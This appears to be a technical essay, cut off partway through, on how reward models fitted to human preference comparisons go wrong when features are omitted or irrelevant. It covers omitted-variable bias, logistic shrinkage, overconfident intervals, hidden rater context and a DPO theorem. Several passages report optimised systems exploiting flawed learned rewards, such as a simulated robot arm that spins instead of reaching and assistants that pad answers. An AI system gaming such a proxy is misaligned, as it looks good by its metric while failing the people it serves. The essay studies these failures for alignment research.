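# Irrelevant and omitted features in reward models learned from human preferences

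## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and the two mistakes in a feature list

A reward model is a formula that assigns a number to an option, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's path across a kitchen. Better options, as judged by the people whose choices the formula is based on, should get higher numbers. Engineers collect these judgments as preference pairs by showing a person two options, recording which one the person picks, and repeating this many thousands of times. They fit the formula to these choices, then train a second system, often a language model, to produce options that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

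The formula computes its number from features, which are measurable properties of an option, such as an answer's length. Whoever chooses the features can include some that people do not care about or omit some that they do.

### An assistant with three features

Take an assistant whose answers differ in correctness, length and number of bullet points. The person comparing them wants correct answers, mildly dislikes long ones, and is indifferent to bullet points. In numbers:

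reward = 2 × correctness − 0.5 × length + 0 × bullet points

The multipliers 2, −0.5 and 0 are the true weights. A reward that is a weighted sum of features, like this one, is called a linear reward.

For each pair of answers, we subtract the features of one from the features of the other. Across all pairs, each feature difference has mean 0 and variance 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of the gap between paired answers. Correctness correlates 0.5 with length, because a right answer tends to need more words, and 0.9 with bullet points, because this assistant happens to use them when its answers are correct. Among pairs with the same gap in correctness, bullet points and length are unrelated, so their overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

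| Feature | True weight | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with length | Correlation with bullet points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Length | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Bullet points | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 |

### From choices to weights

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model has to turn rewards into probabilities of choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

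P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook that shares its title with the survey), starts by giving each option a positive strength. An option's probability of winning is its share of the two strengths combined, and writing each strength as e raised to the reward gives the formula above. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many other derivations of the same formula.

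In the assistant example, an answer that is one unit more correct than its rival and otherwise identical has a reward that is higher by 2, and wins with probability 0.88. An answer that is one unit longer and otherwise identical wins with probability 0.38. An answer that differs only in having more bullet points wins with probability 0.5.

The formula assumes that the person has a stable reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, objects that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the options are complex. The assistant example leaves these problems out so that any error in it comes from the features.

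Let d be the feature differences for a pair, chosen answer minus rejected answer, and let w be the weights. The reward gap is w·d, the sum of each weight times its difference, and the model gives the person's actual choice a probability of σ(w·d). Maximum likelihood fits the weights by making all the recorded choices together as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log σ(w·d) over the pairs. Liu and colleagues note that this is a logistic regression on feature differences, a method that statisticians have understood for decades.

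In a step-by-step fit, each pair moves the weights in the direction of d, in proportion to 1 − σ(w·d), the probability that the current weights give to the choice the person did not make. Pairs that the model already predicts well barely change the weights, and the fit ends when the changes from all the pairs cancel out. If all weights start at zero, a pair in which the chosen answer is one unit more correct, one unit longer and one unit richer in bullet points raises all three weights by the same amount. Only pairs in which the three features don't rise together can undo the undeserved credit for length and bullet points. With enough of those pairs, and with all three features in the model, the estimates settle at 2, −0.5 and 0.

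Some weights can't be learned from the choices. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, and a feature that has the same value in both answers of every pair drops out of d. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) adds the case of two features that always move together, whose effects no amount of data can separate. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, like the 0.9 between correctness and bullet points, the effects can be separated, but doing so takes much more data.

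People also differ in how carefully they choose. Models usually account for this with a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the reward gap, so the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))). *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the parameter for people who guide a robot arm. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β goes to infinity they become a perfect optimiser. Other researchers let β vary between annotators or kinds of prompt. Choices alone cannot separate β from the overall size of the weights, since doubling β and halving every weight leaves each probability unchanged. In the assistant example, β is 1.

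Reward models built on language models have the same form. Engineers typically replace the network's output layer with a small set of weights that turns the final hidden state (the long list of numbers the network computes from the prompt and the answer) into a single score. Those numbers are the features, but nobody chose or named them. Training usually adjusts both the weights and the network that produces the features.

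### Kinds of features

A feature is relevant if its true weight is not zero, meaning that changing it alone makes the option better or worse for the person. Correctness and length are both relevant, even though length counts against an answer.

An irrelevant feature is a candidate whose true weight is zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, describe a customer who chooses a smartphone by its price, camera and interface design, and for whom the place of manufacture may hardly matter. They think most preferences depend on only a few of thousands of features. This assumption is reasonable for smartphones but less obviously safe for essays or medical advice.

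An irrelevant feature is spurious when it correlates with relevant ones in the training data. Place of manufacture would be spurious if most of the good cameras came from one country. In the assistant example, the spurious feature is the number of bullet points. The person does not care about bullet points, but across pairs, the difference in bullet points correlates about 0.87 with the difference in true reward.

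An omitted feature is a relevant feature that the model does not contain. Bobu and colleagues imagine a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's model of what she might want has no term for distance to the table, apart from avoiding collisions, so the robot will interpret her pushes as evidence about the features its model does contain. Engineers who recorded only length and bullet points, both of which a script can count, would likewise omit correctness.

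The last kind, the underspecified feature, is a relevant feature that the model contains but about which the human data provide too little information. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup by demonstrating the movement. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path passes a laptop at varying distances. She wants the cup kept away from the laptop, but she could not attend to everything at once. They model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter, so the demonstrations depend only on the product of that parameter and the feature's weight. A product near zero can mean that she does not care about the laptop or that she was not attending to it, and the data fit both explanations equally well. The same problem arises for answer length in comparisons if the two answers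 in almost every pair are about equally long.

An underspecified feature and an omitted one can produce the same bad behaviour, such as a cup passing too close to the laptop, but they need different repairs. More data about the laptop will fix an underspecified weight, but if the feature was omitted, the model has no weight for that data to adjust. In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot sorts its features into well-supervised, underspecified and irrelevant ones. In the paper's coffee-mug scene, these are the distances to a laptop, a person and an apple, respectively. The sorting assumes that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so it doesn't cover a feature that was never on the list.

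### Two tests of a reward model

The obvious way to check a reward model is to hold back some of the preference pairs, fit the weights on the rest, and count how many of the held-back choices the model predicts. A second way is to optimise against the reward, by training a language model on it or picking the top-scoring answer out of many, and see whether the results are good. A model that passes the first check may still fail the second.

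Suppose a reward model scores the assistant's answers only by their bullet points. If the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution, this model predicts about 72% of new choices. The true reward predicts only about 76%, because the person's choices are noisy. The model is therefore only about four percentage points less accurate than a perfect one, even though it contains no relevant features. Training the assistant to maximise the bullet-point score raises that score without benefiting the person, because the assistant can add bullet points to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

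Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured such a gap in simulated robot tasks, where they knew the true reward and generated the preferences from it. For a task in which a robot arm has to reach a target, they trained a reward model on 52,326 preference pairs, and it classified 96.6% of the test pairs correctly. Behaviour optimised against this model succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for behaviour optimised against the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. The learned reward was 45 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for the successful one, so weak optimisation does not explain the failure. The inputs included joint angles and velocities, which do not affect the true reward in this task, and removing all such distractors greatly improved performance.

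These are small simulated tasks with machine-made labels, so I would not assume the gap is the same size in chatbots, but the mismatch does occur there. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with the performance of the language model trained with that reward model. Accuracy on the examples used in that training predicted performance considerably better. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", which seems about right. The mismatch can also be harmless. In the 12 simulated control tasks of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), some reward models predicted preferences markedly better than others, yet all of them led to behaviour of similar quality.

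The two tests can give different results because they cover different options. Held-out accuracy is an average over the kinds of pairs that people compared. Optimisation favours the options with the highest scores, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. Liu and colleagues point out that the optimised system may also produce answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, where nobody has checked the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in predictive quality the reward-model generalisation gap, and illustrates it with a model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality. The system trained on that model pads its answers, which score well while becoming less useful.

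Without a complete and exact list of features, the builder of a reward model has to choose which mistake to risk. Adding every candidate that comes to mind guards against omissions but lets spurious features in. Trimming the list, by hand or with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, keeps spurious features out but may discard something that people care about. The better choice for a model that only has to predict what people will pick may be the worse one for a model used to train another system.

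## What happens when a relevant feature is left out

Suppose the engineers building the assistant's reward model can count words but can't record whether an answer is correct, so they fit a model with length as its only feature. The person still wants correct answers and mildly dislikes long ones, so the true weight on length is −0.5. The fitted weight is about +0.35, with narrow error bars. Two effects combine to produce this estimate, and one of them also appears in a simpler model than Bradley–Terry.

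### Credit for the missing feature

If the person could report how much better one answer is than the other, with some random error, instead of just choosing one, the engineers could fit the weights by ordinary linear regression.

The correctness and length gaps both have variance 1 and correlate 0.5. An answer that is one unit longer than its rival is therefore, on average, half a unit more correct. That half unit is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the person, and the extra length costs 0.5. Longer answers are better by 0.5 per unit on average, so a regression on length alone gives a weight of +0.5. In general:

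fitted weight = true weight of the kept feature + slope × weight of the omitted feature

Regressing the omitted feature on the kept one gives a slope, which is the average change in the omitted feature per unit of the kept one. If the model keeps several features, the slopes come from regressing the omitted feature on all of them at once. Economists call the resulting error in a kept feature's weight omitted variable bias. It is zero only if that feature's slope is zero or the omitted feature is irrelevant.

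In the assistant example, the weight on length changes sign once the correlation between correctness and length exceeds 0.25. At exactly 0.25 the two terms cancel and the weight is zero, so an engineer would conclude that the person doesn't care about length.

Such reversals may be easier to produce than researchers tend to assume. Masten and Poirier (2026), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, examine a popular robustness measure in economics. The measure is how strongly an omitted variable would have to be related to the feature of interest, compared with the variables already in the regression, to overturn a result. Researchers usually report the value that would bring the estimate to zero. For a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, that value was −32, which makes the finding look very safe, but a value of 0.586 was enough to reverse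 the sign. Masten and Poirier prove that the sign-reversing value is never above 1 unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be. Their proof covers only linear regression and this measure, so it doesn't give a probability of reversal in a reward model.

### Why an unrelated omission still shrinks the weights

In a logistic model, unlike in a linear regression, leaving out a relevant feature biases the weights of the other features even when the omitted feature is uncorrelated with them.

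Suppose for now that correctness and length are uncorrelated, and that one answer in each pair is exactly one unit longer. The longer answer is one unit more correct in half of the pairs and one unit less correct in the other half. In the first half, the longer answer's reward is higher by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and it wins 82% of the time. In the second half, its reward is lower by 2.5, and it wins 8% of the time. Overall, it wins 45% of the time. A model that contains only length needs a weight of −0.21 to match that 45%, which is less than half the size of the true weight, −0.5.

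The weights shrink because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise. It is equivalent to assuming that a person adds a random number, with a variance of about 3.3, to the reward gap and picks the first answer if the total is positive. When correctness is left out, its contribution to the reward gap acts as further noise, and the choices look less predictable. The model's noise level can't be adjusted, so the fit can only account for this with smaller weights.

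Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, give a convenient formula for the size of the effect. They study clinical trials, where random assignment makes the treatment uncorrelated with the patients' other characteristics, so nothing but this shrinkage can distort the estimated effect. They replace the logistic curve with a normal curve of nearly the same shape, and find that leaving out normally distributed features multiplies the kept weights by

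1 / √(1 + 0.346v)

where v is the variance that the omitted features contribute to the reward gap and that the kept features leave unexplained. In the assistant example with no correlation, v is 2² × 1 = 4, the factor is 0.65, and the weight on length goes from −0.5 to −0.32.

The approximation slightly understates the effect of the omission. Solving the fitting equations numerically for the same example gives −0.30. Matthews and Badi found a similar discrepancy when they simulated two million patients with a true treatment weight of 0.5. When they omitted two strong characteristics, the formula predicted 0.220 and the simulation gave 0.206.

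They also applied the formula to a Mayo Clinic trial of 312 liver patients, treating a model with five baseline measurements as the truth. With all five left out, the estimated treatment effect would tend to about 75% of its correct value. Adding one measurement, the level of bilirubin in the blood, would cut the error from about 25% to about 7%, so including a single strong feature can remove most of the error.

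This kind of shrinkage is fairly harmless for a reward model. All the kept weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratios don't change, and neither does the ranking of options that differ only in the kept features. The effect is the same as lowering the rationality parameter β, so the fitted model makes the person seem more careless than they are. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports a related result by the statistician John Neuhaus that, for effects close to zero, the degree of shrinkage doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

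Shrinkage makes weights hard to compare between datasets. If length gets a weight of −0.5 on coding questions and −0.3 on essays, raters may mind length less in essays, or essays may have more relevant qualities that nobody measured. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, discuss this problem in models of how friendships form, which use the same kind of choice formula. They cite work showing that a single weight fitted to several networks can have the wrong sign when the networks differ in how much variation is unexplained. They advise comparing changes in predicted probabilities, which are steadier than weights when researchers fit several models to the same data.

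### Both effects together

When the omitted feature is correlated with a kept one, the kept feature takes on some of the missing weight, and the result then shrinks:

fitted weight ≈ (true weight + slope × omitted weight) / √(1 + 0.346v)

With a correlation of 0.5, length accounts for a quarter of the variance in correctness, so the unexplained part is v = 4 × 0.75 = 3. The weight on length becomes 0.5 / 1.43 = +0.35. The exact numerical solution is +0.33. Other correlations give different weights, although the person is the same throughout:

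| Correlation between correctness and length | Weight on length in a linear regression | Unexplained variance v | Weight on length in the Bradley–Terry model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −1.50 | 3.00 | −1.05 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 4.00 | −0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | 3.00 | +0.35 |
| 0.75 | +1.00 | 1.75 | +0.79 |

When a relevant feature is left out, the estimated weights converge to wrong values as the number of pairs grows. These values make the model's probabilities as close as possible to the real ones, given the features it has. Matthews and Badi call them "least false", and other statisticians call them pseudo-true.

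As the table shows, the weights depend on the answers in the dataset as well as on the rater. The statistician Andreas Buja and his co-authors conclude that, in regression generally, the slopes of a wrong model depend partly on the distribution of the features. If a new assistant's long answers were rambling rather than thorough, the same rater's comparisons of its answers would produce a different weight for length.

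The positive weight of +0.35 fits the choices in this dataset, where longer answers win more often. A model that always picks the longer answer predicts about 56% of the person's choices, while one that uses the true weight of −0.5 on length alone always picks the shorter answer and predicts about 44%. But the positive weight wrongly predicts what would happen if the assistant made its answers longer without making them more correct, and training against the reward depends on that prediction.

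Recording more features doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the engineers count bullet points as well as words, but still can't record correctness. Bullet points correlate 0.9 with correctness, so their weight, about +1.5, includes most of the effect of correctness. Length gets a weight of about −0.23, which has the right sign again, but the reward now depends mostly on bullet points, which the person is indifferent to.

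### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the engineers collected a fresh set of pairs of the same kind. For the length-only model, the usual standard error is about 2.1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If we centre the interval on +0.35, where the estimates converge, we get:

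| Pairs | 95% interval for the weight on length | Contains the true weight of −0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | −0.57 to 1.27 | Yes |
| 100 | −0.06 to 0.76 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.22 to 0.48 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.31 to 0.39 | No |

With 10,000 pairs, the interval around the exact value of +0.33 is 0.29 to 0.37, which is no better. The engineers would report with great confidence that the person likes long answers, whereas with 20 pairs they would at least see that they know very little. Their conclusion would be wrong, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would make them more confident in it.

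*Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (Gueyap Kounga, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations. Its running example is teenage smoking, where an unmeasured taste for risk affects both whether students smoke and whom they befriend. When the unmeasured trait changed over time, ordinary logistic regressions were biased, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew. Adding the average characteristics of a student's friends as stand-ins for the missing trait didn't remove the bias.

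A Bayesian method keeps a distribution of possible weights instead of a single estimate, but this doesn't necessarily make it more cautious when a feature is missing. It starts from a prior, which describes what the engineers believe before seeing any data, and multiplies the prior probability of each weight by the probability that weight gives to the recorded choices to get the posterior. This calculation only compares weights within the model, and every version of this model leaves out the correctness feature.

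If the only candidates for the weight on length are the true −0.5 and the best-fitting +0.33, a typical run of pairs multiplies the odds in favour of +0.33 by about 1.09 per pair. Starting from even odds, they reach roughly 4,000 to one after 100 pairs and more than 10³⁶ to one after 1,000. An engineer who began a million times more confident in −0.5 would be at even odds after about 165 pairs. Ruling out positive weights in advance wouldn't recover the true weight either, because the posterior would then concentrate just below zero.

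Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the general theory. Under suitable conditions, the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on the parameter whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. With enough data, the posterior approaches a narrow normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate. One condition is that the prior is not too strong for the amount of data, and Bochkina works through an example where the posterior misses even the best-fitting parameter.

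A more flexible model doesn't help if it has the same inputs. A neural network that receives only the lengths of two answers could learn the exact probability that the longer one wins and still be unable to separate length from correctness. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) criticise the common assumption that uncertainty about the model can be ignored if the learner is flexible. They argue that this holds only when every relevant feature is available and measured without error. They also point out that whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance depends on what someone has measured. A die roll is random to anyone who doesn't know the die's exact starting position and motion. Likewise, choices that depend on correctness appear partly random when only length is measured.

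### What robust standard errors repair

The usual standard errors assume that the model is correct. Statisticians have a well-known alternative for models that may not be, often called robust or sandwich standard errors. To see how they work, let D be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the fitted weights, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. Let V be the variance of the individual pairs' pulls on the weights, the same pulls that drive the step-by-step fit. For n independent pairs:

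usual variance = D⁻¹ / n

robust variance = D⁻¹ V D⁻¹ / n

The robust formula is called a sandwich because V sits between two copies of D⁻¹. In a correct model, V equals D and the two formulas agree. In a wrong model they can differ, and Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, note that with enough data the robust formula still accurately describes the spread of the estimates. However, that spread is around the best-fitting wrong weights.

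In the assistant example, the robust formula makes almost no difference. The length-only model predicts the share of wins almost perfectly at any given length gap, so V and D agree to within 1%, and the interval at 10,000 pairs still runs from 0.31 to 0.39.

King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, recommend treating a large difference between usual and robust standard errors as a warning that the model is wrong. This is good advice when such a difference appears, but none would appear with the assistant's reward model. Engineers would need other evidence to discover the omission, such as comparisons designed to separate length from correctness.

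David Freedman made a blunter objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (edited by Collier, Sekhon and Stark, 2012). He argued that if a model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too. If it is badly wrong, a better standard error only measures the uncertainty in estimating a parameter that probably means nothing, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". Hoff and Wakefield are more hopeful because they think the best-fitting parameter is, in many problems, the quantity researchers wanted. Their view suits a reward model that only has to predict choices, but Freedman's objection applies if a company plans to use the reward model for training.

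Bayesian posteriors have the same two problems, a wrong centre and sometimes a wrong width. The width of an ordinary posterior depends only on D, so it can be wrong whenever D and V differ. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that the resulting intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the share of intervals that contain their target can be arbitrarily far from the nominal 95%, even when the wrong model identifies the quantity of interest. *Variational bagging* (2025) is motivated by the same mismatch and aims to produce more reliable posteriors.

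One correction, by Hoff and Wakefield, builds the posterior directly from the robust formula. Other methods in Bochkina's review raise the likelihood to a power, usually below one, so each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, it would take about 330 pairs instead of 165 to overcome the engineer's million-to-one prior. The posterior would be wider, but with enough data it would still concentrate on the same wrong weight.

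The corrections matter more when pairs aren't independent. If one rater with unusual taste supplies 500 comparisons, those comparisons contain less information than 500 comparisons from 500 people. Grouping the pairs by rater when calculating the standard error accounts for this, much as Gueyap Kounga groups observations by student. This usually gives a wider interval, which is an improvement, but the estimate at its centre stays the same.

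### Missing facts about the rater

A reward model also usually lacks facts about the person comparing the answers, such as their expertise, income or mood. Comparisons offer some protection against this omission. Suppose a generous rater values every answer three points more than a strict one does. The three points are added to both rewards, so they cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. This holds even if the rater's generosity changes from day to day, because the same person judges both answers at about the same time.

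A reward model that leaves out a trait of the raters can misrepresent their average preference when that trait changes how much a feature matters. For example, four raters in five might like long answers and put a weight of +1 on length, while one in five has to read on a tiny screen and puts a weight of −6 on it. The average weight is −0.4, so an extra unit of length makes people worse off on average. But when two answers differ by one unit of length, the first group picks the longer one 73% of the time and the second group almost never does, so the longer answer wins about 59% of comparisons overall. A single reward model fitted to these choices gives length a positive weight.

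The omitted feature in this case is an interaction, the product of the rater's trait and the length gap. It can flip the sign even if it doesn't correlate with length. The shrinkage formula above assumes that the omitted part is spread symmetrically around its average, but here it is skewed, because many raters mildly like length and a few intensely dislike it. The logistic curve flattens at the extremes, so an intense dislike has much less effect than its size would suggest.

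Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem as one of hidden context, meaning any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms the students who depend on the grant.

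They prove that a reward model fitted to such pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the probability that it beats another option, averaged over all the options. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Averaged over its two rivals, each answer scores as follows:

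| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned reward puts B above A, although most raters prefer A to B. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) emphasises that Borda counting can fail to select such an option. That isn't obviously a bad result here, since B is nobody's last choice. The result's dependence on C seems harder to defend, because nobody ranks C first, yet A would win if C were removed from the data.

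Borda counting also rewards strategic answers. If the raters in the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would rank first.

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover every pair of options equally often, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Since the model can already give any score, a bigger network would not fix the problem of hidden context. The assumption about pairs is less realistic. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have few candidates, whereas a language model has an enormous number of possible answers and changes while people are still collecting data. The Borda result is better read as an explanation of how pooling works than as a prediction of how a particular chatbot will rank its answers.

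Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent, zero-average noise to every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because income matters much more for some answers than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. The comparisons record which answer won but not by how much, so a student who needs the grant to afford college and one who finds it mildly useful can choose the same answer and be indistinguishable in the data.

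They tested the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of it, raters picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model doesn't receive the instruction the rater was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tried them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

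| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model rates the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases, partly because a harmful answer that does what the user asked looks helpful. This fits the theory but doesn't show that Borda counting in particular is responsible, since many other ways of mixing the two goals would also give a result between the extremes.

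The hidden context in HH-RLHF is easy to identify because the raters had different instructions, but hidden context can also be the rater's own condition, which is harder to identify. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label for long periods under stress may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer emotional reassurance sooner. In their model, each state has its own Bradley–Terry rewards, and the training data reflect the average of the resulting choice probabilities. They argue that if states vary independently around a normal one, the effect is like ordinary label noise, and more labels reduce it. If most raters are strained most of the time, more labels do not remove the shift, even when the raters never influence one another.

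Collecting more labels reduces the random error in the fitted weights, but it doesn't correct their shrinkage. A rater whose weights fluctuate symmetrically around their normal values still makes less predictable choices than a steady rater, so the fitted weights will be too small.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that the shift occurs. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Existing datasets are poorly suited to detecting the shift because they rarely record how long the rater had been working or what they had just been reading, though they often include the time of each judgment and sometimes an identifier for the rater.

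## What happens when irrelevant features are included

Suppose the engineers can now record correctness as well as length. They also count bullet points in case people care about them, but this person doesn't. If the model contains every relevant feature and the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes the person's choices, the extra feature does no lasting harm, unlike the omission of a relevant one. As the number of pairs grows, the estimated weights on correctness, length and bullet points still converge to 2, −0.5 and 0.

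With a limited number of preference pairs, the estimated weight on bullet points differs from its true value of zero by a random amount, so the model rewards or penalises bullet points by that amount.

### The price of an extra feature

In the assistant example, the variance of the estimated weight on bullet points is approximately

6.2 / (n × (1 − R²))

where n is the number of pairs and R² is the share of the variance in bullet points that the other features can predict. The 6.2 reflects how noisy the person's choices are. It is 1 divided by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins.

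Bullet points correlate 0.9 with correctness, and length carries no further information about them, so R² is 0.9² = 0.81. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3:

| Correlation of bullet points with correctness | Variance multiplied by | Standard error with 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 620 |
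| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.18 | 3,300 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.56 | 31,000 |

The multiplier is large because the fit can estimate the weight on bullet points only from the part of their variation that correctness doesn't predict. That part is 19% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9 and 2% at 0.99.

Including bullet points as a feature also makes the weight on correctness less certain. With 1,000 pairs, its standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.21. The standard error for length stays at 0.09, because bullet points and length are unrelated once correctness is known.

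Errors in the weights of correlated features partly cancel. If the weight on bullet points is 0.1 too high, the weight on correctness is on average 0.09 too low, so predictions hardly change for pairs in which the two features rise together. If the model is correct and the number of training comparisons, n, is large, each extra feature lowers the average log-probability of new choices by about 1/(2n), whatever its correlations. Held-out accuracy is therefore nearly the same whether an extra feature is harmless or correlates 0.99 with correctness. The two cases differ when the model is used on wrong answers with many bullet points.

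A single irrelevant feature adds little error, but engineers may add hundreds. With 1,000 pairs and 100 irrelevant features that are unrelated to anything else, each weight is off by about 0.08. Together, these errors add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.8 to the estimated reward gap, compared with 1.8 for the true gap. Ten times as many pairs would cut the noise to about 0.25. If there are more than half as many features as pairs, the model can usually fit even random preferences perfectly, and the maximum likelihood weights grow without bound. When most of the true weights are zero, a sparsity penalty can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed.

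So far, more data cures the problem. A recent theorem appears to contradict this.

### A theorem about unlimited data

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves that preference training generally leaves weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data. A post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), adds that this is true even if none of the preference data are wrong. According to the post, the training makes AIs "care about every feature of actions that correlates with true value" in the training data. In the assistant example, however, the weight on bullet points tends to zero even though they correlate 0.87 with the true reward. The theorem's assumptions explain how both results can hold.

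Moya and colleagues mainly study direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts a language model directly on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO still has an implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward rises when training makes the answer more probable than it was under the original model. Their assumptions are:

- **A linear reward.** The log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant that cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO then becomes logistic regression on feature differences, the same calculation as in the assistant example.
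- **Small reward gaps.** The gaps stay well below 1, so a straight line can replace the logistic curve: σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. The authors call this the local regime.
- **A KL penalty.** DPO includes a cost for moving away from the original language model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Indifference to spurious features.** Changing a spurious feature while keeping the relevant ones fixed doesn't change the person's preference.

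The theorem doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It depends only on averages of the feature differences, whatever process produced them.

Let μ be the average feature difference, winner minus loser, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of feature differences. In the small-gap approximation, the fitted weights of the implicit reward are

w = 2 Σ⁻¹ μ

The implicit reward does not depend on the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty makes the language model change less, but DPO multiplies that change by a larger constant to get this reward, and the two effects cancel.

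For a single spurious feature, we can rearrange the formula:

spurious weight = 2 × (winners' average surplus of the feature − the surplus their relevant features predict) / (variance of the feature that the relevant features don't predict)

Moya and colleagues split the same quantity into two terms, mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. The first comes from winners having more of the spurious feature than losers do, and the second from the correlation between spurious and relevant features. They prove that if either the surplus or the correlation is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only on a set of zero volume among all possible values of μ and Σ.

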